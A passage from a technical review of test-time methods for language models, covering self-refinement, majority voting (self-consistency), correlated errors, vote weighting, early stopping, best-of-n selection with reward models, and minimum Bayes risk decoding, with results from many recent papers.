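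Huang and colleagues also found that weak first prompts had inflated some gains. In Self-Refine's task of writing a sentence with many required words, the instructions for feedback were clearer than those for the draft. With a better first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and refining that draft lowered the score to 75.1. They also argued that a refinement loop should be compared with other methods that use the same number of calls.

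*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned these objections into a standard for experiments. A fair test starts from the best first answer the model can give with the resources available. For example, a scheme that uses a search engine for the revision should also use it for the draft. Running code is an exception, because there is nothing to run until a draft exists.

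By this standard, they found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks. The bottleneck was producing the feedback. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, or after training on large amounts of correction data. It also worked on a few tasks with unusually favourable properties, such as answers that break into parts the model can check separately.

### Reasoning tasks with newer models

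Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports that account, with more successes where answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave models SAT logic puzzles, in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. One unaided revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Across the models, the revision made right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of puzzles. A model may be able to check a solution that it could not find at the first attempt, which answers Huang and colleagues' question for at least one kind of task.

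Other gains in the study should be interpreted more carefully. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. It corrected about 17% of its wrong answers but changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its score rose only because it had so few right answers at the start. If those questions had five options each, replacing every first answer with a different option chosen at random would have raised the score to 21.6%.

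In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, GSM8K and a test of causal inference. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain on GSM8K was Llama-3.1-8B's, from 17.4% to 43.0%, which raises Kamoi and colleagues' question of whether a better first prompt would have produced the same gain. Even as it made this gain, the model changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. In a comparison of five revision instructions on the reading test, all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, and wording that pushed the model to change its answer made more right answers wrong than it corrected.

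Zhang also tried a gate, a small program that uses features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to revise it. With Qwen2.5-7B on the reading test, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. With another Qwen model on the causal test, the gate blocked every useful change, preventing a gain of nearly 28 points. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

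Models trained to reason still gain little from a further round of revision. *RefineBench* tested 34 models and found that unaided revision changed their pass rates by between −2.5 and +2.6 points, with GPT-5 rising from 27.5% to 29.1%. DeepSeek-R1 checked its work at length in its first reply, but its reasoning then became 70% shorter, and by the third turn it was mostly confirming what it had already written. A model that revises inside its chain of thought has already made the easy corrections. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

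More rounds rarely help, because the loop gets stuck. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) ran Self-Refine and two related schemes on olympiad mathematics and reasoning games. They looked for attractors, sets of answers that the loop seldom leaves once it reaches them. On average, 54% of runs entered one within the first four versions. They estimate that at least 7.7% of the attractors were wrong even though the same scheme could have reached a right answer. Switching between two models during a run lowered the chance of getting stuck by 21 percentage points on average.

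### Rewriting prose

A letter or an essay is seldom simply right or wrong, so r and d don't directly apply. Researchers usually ask a judge which version is better, and the result depends on the judge. Madaan and colleagues had people compare versions without knowing which was which, and also used GPT-4 as a substitute for the human judges. They reported a correlation of 68% to 82% between the human and GPT-4 judgments, depending on the task.

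A checklist makes the judgement more concrete. On *RefineBench*'s law problems, which include essay questions from the California bar exam, unaided revision raised Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0. Both gained much less in mathematics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, so these results don't establish that legal writing in general suits self-refinement.

For style, the most favourable evidence comes from *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.5 rewrote 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each, with instructions to improve the writing and preserve every claim and number. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the original, first and tenth versions of ten of the abstracts. It chose the tenth every time and found no change of meaning.

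But these scores come from one model rating ten short texts, with no human readers. The first rewrite changed the text more than any later one, yet it raised the conciseness score only from 3.9 to 4.2, while the other nine raised it from 4.2 to 5.0. A model judge may give high scores to a style that human readers may not like.

### Convergence and drift

In the same experiment, the abstracts soon stopped changing. At temperature 0, the first rewrite altered about 6% of the text and the tenth 0.03%. All 50 abstracts reached a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, small wording changes continued, but the text still settled. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once two rounds in a row each change less than 2% of the characters and less than 3% of the word count.

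If a model revises a text until it stops changing, the result is stable under that prompt but not necessarily the best version. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across several models, prompts and text lengths, repeated paraphrasing settles into a cycle of the same few versions.

Repeated revision can also make a text worse. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that edited arguments for up to eleven rounds to make them more appropriate. As the models kept editing for that one quality, the arguments became generic and less fluent, and lost some of their original intent.

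Drift is worse when the instruction changes each round. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports tests of 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from program code to music notation. After 20 interactions, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted a quarter of the content on average, through rare but severe errors. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result, because their model worked on a short text and received the same instruction every time, including an order to preserve the content. When the edits keep changing, the text has no stable form to reach.

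A document that loses a quarter of its content in 20 steps loses an average of about 1.4% per step, which is easy to miss when comparing each version only with the previous one. Anyone who uses a model for many rounds of editing should therefore keep the original and check the facts and figures in each new version against it.

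## Independent samples decided by a vote

Self-consistency samples several answers to the same question, each in a fresh context, and returns the most frequent final answer. The calls are independent, so they can run at the same time. A mistake in one also doesn't carry over to the others, unlike in self-refinement, where each call builds on the previous draft and an early mistake can survive every round. A program can count the votes without judging the reasoning, because it only needs to recognise when two answers are the same.

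### How the vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the scheme. A program sends one prompt m times at a temperature above 0. Reply i contains a chain of thought rᵢ and a final answer aᵢ, which the program extracts, for example by reading the number after "The answer is". It then returns

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

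Here 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if reply i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The argmax picks the answer with the most votes, using only the final answer from each chain.

The count estimates something that one reply cannot show. Many different chains can lead to the same answer, so the probability of an answer a to a question x is a sum over all of them:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

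Greedy decoding follows a single chain, which may end in an answer that few other chains reach. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between them. PaLM's greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40 miles. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The scheme relies on correct chains usually agreeing on the answer even when their methods differ, and on wrong chains usually giving different answers from one another.

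Wang and colleagues used Wei and colleagues' solved examples to test four models, the smallest being UL2, with 20 billion parameters, and the largest PaLM. They drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4% with the vote. A version of GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, but UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, PaLM rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

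Those comparisons used 40 calls for voting and one for the baseline. Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of using 40 calls, but sampling one prompt 40 times and voting still scored higher. With LaMDA on GSM8K, it scored 27.7%, against 19.2% for a vote over greedy outputs from 40 different orderings of the prompt's examples. Choosing the sample the model gave the highest probability also gained much less than voting. Most of the benefit of voting came from the first five or ten samples.

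### A plurality is enough

The right answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. It only needs more than any single wrong answer. Three cases show how much depends on the wrong answers:

- The right answer has a probability of 60%, and there is one wrong answer at 40%.
- The right answer has a probability of 40%, and six wrong answers have 10% each.
- The right answer has a probability of 40%, and one wrong answer has 45%. The other 15% consists of wrong answers that never repeat.

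In the first case, a vote among five samples is right if at least three of them are right. The probability of this is 10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵, or about 68%. The table shows the vote's accuracy for larger numbers of samples, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | 60% right, one wrong answer at 40% | 40% right, six wrong answers at 10% | 40% right, one wrong answer at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
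| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 60% | 45% |
| 25 | 85% | 95% | 39% |
| 100 | 98% | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4% |

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) traces the usual justification for voting to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each attempt is right more than half the time and errors are independent, the majority converges on the correct answer as the number of attempts grows. This justification covers only the first case. The second case shows that voting can also work when each attempt is right half the time or less.

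In the third case, the vote helps a little at first because it discards errors that never repeat. With more samples, the rival answer's five-point lead decides the vote more often, and accuracy falls towards zero. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" (the mode is the most frequent value) and proves that accuracy falls exponentially with the number of samples whenever a wrong answer leads. Average accuracy over many questions can also rise and then fall. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced such a curve to a mix of easy questions, on which accuracy improves with more calls, and hard ones, on which it gets worse.

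The last two columns both start at 40%, so we can't predict how well a model will do in a vote from its accuracy on single samples. A log that marks each sample only as right or wrong generally isn't enough to determine the accuracy of a vote either, because it doesn't show which answers agreed (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026, *Which Answers Agree?*).

### Shared errors

Samples from one model are independent in the sense that each is a separate draw. But they all come from the same distribution, and if a question misleads the model, it misleads most of the draws. Over a set of questions, this appears as correlation between errors. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, N attempts are worth only

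N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* gives the example of eight attempts at ρ = 0.3, which are worth 2.6. However large N becomes, N_eff stays below 1/ρ, or about 3.3 here.

The formula describes how much the share of right votes varies, so a low N_eff doesn't by itself make the vote wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) distinguishes two cases for votes between a right and a wrong option. If the shared causes of error never push accuracy below one half on any question, the vote still converges on the right option, but more slowly. If they push accuracy below one half on some questions, the vote fails on those questions however many samples it has.

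Making the attempts more different from each other does not always solve the problem. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that the problem remained in competition mathematics even when each attempt had its own strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Using different models can fail as well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

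### What reasoning does to the errors

Models trained to reason are right more often, which might help voting, but reasoning also changes how their remaining errors are distributed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this change with Qwen3, a family of open-weight models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights, so any difference between the two modes must come from the reasoning and not from training data or size. The experiment used Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters in both modes, plus four other models. Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples.

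Althoubi's main measure is the collision index, which is the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem, picked at random, give the same wrong answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose five samples are wrong, and three give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. Then C = (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. C is 1 when all the wrong samples agree and 0 when no two do.

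Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons (five problem sets at two model sizes), with a median rise of 0.13. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond has four-option questions in graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions from many subjects.

| Problems | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Problems with under half the samples right, off | Problems with under half the samples right, on |
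|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

The reasoning mode makes mistakes on fewer and harder problems, so the two index columns average over different sets. To check whether this explained the rise in the index, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems. The evidence lies mainly in the consistency of the differences, because each one is uncertain and four of the original ten could be zero. A plausible explanation is that longer reasoning removes careless slips, which vary between samples, but leaves misunderstandings that produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

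The last two columns show an effect in the other direction. If most samples for a problem are right, the vote is right however the errors fall. Their distribution can matter only where fewer than half are right, and reasoning shrank that group by a factor of 2.7 on average. (The group includes problems with no right sample at all, which no vote can rescue.)

The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points for the non-reasoning models and 1.1 points for the reasoning models. But the reasoning models had much less room to improve, and both groups achieved about a quarter of their possible improvement.

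### Worse on most questions, better on average

On hard questions, voting can lower accuracy on more questions than it improves and still raise the average. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two older models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

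Both can be true because a vote can't lower accuracy on a question by more than the accuracy of a single sample. For example, a test might have ten questions. On six of them, the right answer has a probability of 15% and a wrong answer is the most likely, so a large vote lowers accuracy from 15% to almost zero. On the other four, the right answer has a probability of 65%, and the vote raises accuracy to almost 100%. Six questions lose about 15 points and four gain about 35, which raises the average from 35% to about 40%. Bahuguna's data show the same pattern, with a largest loss of 47 points and a largest gain of 70.

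The vote is still worthwhile for someone who cares about the total score, because the questions it harmed were mostly ones that a single sample would have got wrong anyway. But nobody knows in advance which questions it will harm. Bahuguna tried a gate that drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise took the full vote of 64. With the gate, Qwen's accuracy was 36.8%, practically the same as with 64 samples every time, so the gate reduced the number of calls but did not avoid the harm.

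Yang, Li and colleagues found the same mixture in models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They compared a vote over five samples with one greedy answer and counted the wrong answers the vote repaired and the right answers it spoiled, as in the arithmetic of revision. Depending on the model and the problem set, the vote repaired 4% to 12.5% of all answers and spoiled 3% to 10.5%. In one of the eight combinations of model and problem set, it spoiled more than it repaired, and accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. In 80% to 90% of the cases where the vote spoiled a right answer, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes.

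### Little left to gain

Voting also has little room to improve models that are already very accurate. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and concluded that the technique had become wasteful. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH-500 problems with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. The smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA from 20 samples, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples.

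The evidence for a decline is weak. Loo tested Flash-Lite on 250 questions, so a difference of 0.4 points is one question. The experiment also used a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, as self-consistency does, and this change could have caused the decline.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement from 98% to 99.6% removes four fifths of its errors, though on a benchmark this small that means only a few problems. Whether using fifteen times the tokens is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. It probably isn't for a homework question, but it may be for a calculation that other work will depend on.

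### Weighting the votes

If some samples are more trustworthy than others, counting them equally wastes information. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the reply, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with the weights and 74.4% without, because the model gave right and wrong replies very similar probabilities.

Later researchers have proposed many other weights, such as the model's stated confidence or its certainty about the final token. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five problem sets. None of the 280 combinations beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, high confidence in the answer token predicted a right answer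 with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. Its method gives shorter chains more weight, on the grounds that models often write at length when they are stuck. Two parameters control how the weight falls with length, and the program adjusts them as it runs, treating samples that agree with the plain vote as right and the others as wrong. In three groups of experiments, average accuracy rose from 57.1% with plain voting to 58.9%, from 71.8% to 73.7%, and from 56.7% to 62.4%.

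Part of that advantage may come from how the methods were compared. In the first and third groups, the scores for plain voting come from earlier papers, so the two methods did not count the same samples. The gains were also uneven. With Phi-4 on one half of the 2025 AIME problems, plain voting scored 93.3% and the weighted vote 79.4%. In a separate experiment where the researchers ran both methods themselves, the weighted vote had the higher average for both models. Althoubi's result doesn't rule out a small average benefit, since a gain of a point or so is hard to detect in any single combination. Length is a reasonable weight to try, but developers would need to test it on their own task.

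### Stopping early

A vote with a fixed number of samples draws as many for easy questions as for hard ones. Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023, draws samples one at a time and stops once the leading answer seems unlikely to be overtaken. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains the stopping rule. The rule starts by treating every value of θ, the leader's true share, as equally plausible. After v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, θ has a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and the program stops when the probability that θ exceeds one half passes a threshold.

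With a threshold of 95%, three votes to none are not enough, because the probability is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Four to none gives 97%, so the program stops after four matching samples. If one sample disagrees, the program needs six votes to one. Loo cites a reduction of up to 7.9 times in the number of samples for this rule, with a loss in accuracy of less than 0.1%. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of such rules, the leader must be at least two votes ahead before the program can stop.

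Other rules rely on fewer samples that provide stronger evidence. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* has the model solve a problem once in prose and once by writing a program, and treats agreement between the two answers as a strong reason to stop. Because the methods are so different, they are less likely to lead to the same mistake, though the model can still misread the question in the same way both times.

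All these rules predict which answer would win a longer vote. They don't measure whether that answer is right, so when a wrong answer is ahead, the vote reaches the wrong result sooner.

Agreement within a single chain is a much weaker signal. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested a rule that interrupts a reasoning model at intervals, asks for its current answer and stops it when three confident answers in a row match. The answers at that point were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same chains ran to the end. The three answers all depend on the same unfinished reasoning, so they aren't independent votes.

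### Prefix consistency

Another approach uses extra tokens to test the samples. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought after 75% of its tokens and have the model write the rest again. If the new ending gives the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. If the two endings give different answers, each answer gets a fraction of a vote (one eighth in the version that did best on the hardest problems).

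The method works because models reproduce right answers more often than wrong ones. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B reproduced right answers 66% of the time and wrong ones 22% of the time. Right answers had the higher rate for all five models on all four problem sets.

Iwase and colleagues prove what this is worth when there are two possible answers. Let π be the probability that a sample is right, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear. Samples whose two endings disagree add the same fraction to both sides and cancel out. Of the rest, a share πr_C supports the right answer and (1 − π)r_W the wrong one. In the long run the right answer therefore wins if

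π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

In a plain vote between two answers, π must exceed one half. With rates of 66% and 22%, the threshold would fall to 25%. Real problems have more than two answers and the rates vary between them, so this example illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the gain.

In the experiments, prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to reach the level at which plain voting stops improving, counting the tokens for the rewritten endings. It did best where single samples were well below that level. On one of the easier combinations, it needed more tokens than plain voting, and Adaptive-Consistency was clearly better.

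This success is compatible with Althoubi's negative result. Althoubi tested confidence signals taken from text the model had already written, while prefix consistency gets new evidence about each sample by cutting its chain of thought and having the model continue from the cut. The method can't be used when a company hides the chain of thought or doesn't let callers write the start of a reply.

### When voting still pays

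Voting suits questions with short answers that a program can match, where the model is often wrong but its errors vary. A developer can test for this by drawing perhaps ten samples for each of a few dozen questions with known answers and counting how often the right answer is the most common. If one wrong answer usually gets the most votes, more samples will not help, and the developer needs a better model, more information in the context or a way to check answers. If single samples are almost always right, the extra calls mostly confirm the first answer.

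If the check is favourable, five to ten samples are a sensible start. A fixed number of samples can run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest. A stopping rule makes sense if cost matters more than speed, but if it draws samples one at a time, the user has to wait for each in turn.

The vote also gives a rough measure of confidence, though how good a measure depends on the task. In Althoubi's data for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 in reasoning mode, a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement among its samples than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time on MATH-500, but only 74% on GPQA Diamond. For Bahuguna's Llama model, even the answers with the highest agreement were right only 28.6% of the time. Low agreement is a good reason to look at a question again, but on hard questions even high agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

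Voting is hard to apply to open-ended writing because it needs matching answers, and two letters or essays almost never match. A program can group texts by meaning and return one from the largest group, but this selects the most typical reply, which may not be the best. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tried this with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Accuracy in mathematics rose with the number of samples, but results on open-ended tasks barely changed. Voting can still settle a narrow question inside a writing task, such as whether a complaint asks for a refund, because there are few possible answers and a program can count them.

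## Choosing or combining several drafts

Voting can't be used to choose among ten essays, summaries of a report or proofs of a theorem, because no two of them match. A program can use such drafts in three other ways. It can have an evaluator score them and return the one with the highest score (best-of-n). It can return the draft that agrees best with the rest. Or it can call a model again to write a new text from the drafts.

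### Best-of-n and coverage

In best-of-n, a program samples n replies y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x, has an evaluator give each a score u(x, yᵢ), and returns

ŷ = argmaxᵢ u(x, yᵢ)

The evaluator is often a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate a reply.

Methods that only select among drafts, including voting, are limited by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. If each independent sample solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10%, sixteen samples give 81%. Essays have no single right answer, but the chosen essay can still be no better than the best draft.

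A developer can compare accuracy with coverage to decide whether to improve the evaluator or the drafts. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) made this comparison on a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. The system produced five candidates per puzzle and ranked them by how well they reproduced the examples. A candidate picked at random was right 46.4% of the time. With two attempts allowed, the top-ranked candidates solved 57.5% of the puzzles, about 95% of the coverage, so better selection could have added very little.

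On multiple-choice tests, coverage means much less. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time.

### Overruling a vote

Coverage also shows how much a better selector could improve on a vote. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open-weight reasoning models and drew 16 samples per question. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared among the samples in 87.7%, so a perfect selector would have gained 9.3 points. It could have corrected 43% of the wrong votes, since in the rest no sample had the right answer.

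A method that generates new answers can get past this limit. Ma and Zhang collected eight more attempts at each question and replaced the voted answer only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different one. They call a replacement a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it does the reverse. The new attempts came from the same model, from running programs the model wrote, or from one of the other two models. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points, which equals rescues minus regressions per 100 cases.

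| Source of the eight attempts | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs | +2.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model overrode only 1% of votes at k = 5 and none at k = 7, as expected when samples share their errors. Programs produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases at k = 5, and 2.59 rescues and no regressions at k = 6. The more accurate models produced 9.04 rescues per 100 cases at k = 5 but only 0.52 when all eight attempts had to agree. The changes from less accurate models were all small enough to be due to chance.

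Overrides from a more accurate model improved accuracy, but using that model alone worked about as well. The weakest of the three models scored 69.6% by itself and 83.6% with overrides from the strongest. A plain vote among the strongest model's eight attempts scored 84.0%, so the weaker model's 16 samples added nothing. The results for programs are more useful, but they rest on few questions. At k = 8, programs changed the vote on only eight of the 150 questions.

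### Why more drafts can make the choice worse

Drawing more samples gives best-of-n more chances to pick a wrong reply that the evaluator mistakenly scores highly, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Suppose that one reply in a hundred is wrong but has some feature that earns it a top score. The chance of getting at least one such reply is about 4% with four samples and over 99% with 512, so with 512 samples the program will nearly always return a wrong reply.

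Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect with a small Llama model, an open reward model and up to 512 samples per problem. Accuracy rose at first and then fell:

| Problems | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

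In one GSM8K problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. Among 1,000 replies, the reward model gave the highest score to a long, numbered solution that halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and answered 50 instead of 100. On another problem, it ranked a short, correct reply 976th out of 1,000. The reward model had learned to give high scores to text that looks thorough, and a larger sample contains more wrong answers that look thorough.

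The best n depends on the evaluator and the task. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where true quality peaks. It also shows that, as selection gets stronger, quality may instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer can't tell which is happening from the evaluator's scores, because the top score rises with n in every case. To choose n, the developer needs some problems with known answers, or human ratings of some of the chosen drafts.

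Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by subtracting a penalty for unusual replies. They trained a small network on typical replies to predict the reward model's internal features. The penalty was the network's prediction error, which is larger for text unlike its training data. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K was still 81.1% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, where the reward model was a poor evaluator, choosing the most familiar-looking reply by the penalty alone scored 22.1%, while using the penalty and the reward model together scored 11.0%.

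When sampled answers can match, a program can also combine an evaluator with a vote, so that one inflated score doesn't decide the result. In *Chronos*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to score a chain of thought from the model's confidence at each of its last 2,048 tokens. The program keeps the top tenth of 128 samples and weights their votes by score. With a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on the February 2025 HMMT mathematics contest from 60.6% with a plain vote to 74.4%. On a similar contest, AIME 2025, the two methods tied at 86.7%. HMMT has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems. Still, it suggests that a trained scorer can use information that the fixed confidence formulas in Althoubi's tests did not capture.

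The evaluator can also compare drafts in pairs, which may be easier than scoring each one alone. *Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest problem whose answer is 254. Six models answered 2, 254, 128, 128, 0 and 4. A vote picks 128. Best-of-n picks 0, because the judge gave that solution full marks and every other one 0.2 or less. The paper's method combines the judge's pairwise preferences for all the candidates and picks 254. The example was chosen to show the method at its best, and a knockout tournament using the same judge eliminated 254 in the second round. It still shows how one bad score can decide best-of-n, while comparing every pair spreads the decision over many judgements.

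### Picking the most typical draft

Picking the most typical draft extends voting to texts that don't match exactly. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest version, in which a program puts all the replies into one prompt and asks the model which is most consistent with the others. With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, universal self-consistency scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for an ordinary vote, so the model could approximate a vote count without anyone extracting the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful replies rose from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%.

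For summaries of government reports, asking for the most consistent draft raised overlap with an expert's summary from 38.8 to 40.2 on a standard 100-point scale. Asking for the most detailed draft instead raised it to 42.4. Consistency was therefore not quite the right criterion for this task, and a user who knows what makes a good summary is better off asking for that.

The method also depends on the model reading a long prompt well. Accuracy on GSM8K fell with 16 samples. Chen and colleagues found that shuffling the replies barely changed the average results with eight samples, but researchers who later used much longer lists found that the model picked the first reply more than half the time. Both findings can hold because, if the replies are already in random order, picking by position amounts to picking at random, and shuffling them doesn't change the average result.

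Minimum Bayes risk decoding makes the comparison explicit. The program measures the similarity s(yᵢ, yⱼ) of every pair of drafts and returns the draft with the highest average similarity to the others. For example, four summaries might have these similarities:

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | – | 0.1 | 0.50 |
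| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.13 |

The program returns B. D might be a poor summary, or it might be the only one that includes the report's main point, and the table doesn't show which. If s is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the method becomes an ordinary vote, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out.

The choice of s greatly affects the results. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, drew 30 replies from each of five Llama models and tried several measures as s. They tested them on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compares a model's replies to open-ended instructions with GPT-4's replies. Compared with greedy decoding, simple word overlap raised the average win rate by 1.3 points, while a measure based on numerical representations of meaning lowered it by 1.4. The best measure, a small judge model that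 scored each reply using another reply as its reference, raised the win rate by 3.6 points. The same judge raised it by only 1.7 points when it scored each reply alone and the program chose the highest-scoring one.

That comparison favours typicality over best-of-n, but typicality needs more judgements. Comparing 30 replies with one another takes 870 judgements, while marking each once takes 30. The gains levelled off at about 20 replies. They were largest in writing tasks, including creative writing and recommendations, and smaller in mathematics and coding.

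### Writing a new text from the drafts

A further model call that merges drafts isn't limited by coverage, because it can produce a correct solution even when every draft is wrong. For example, it can combine the correct first half of one failed solution with the correct second half of another. It can also make the best draft worse, so merging needs to be compared with choosing one draft.

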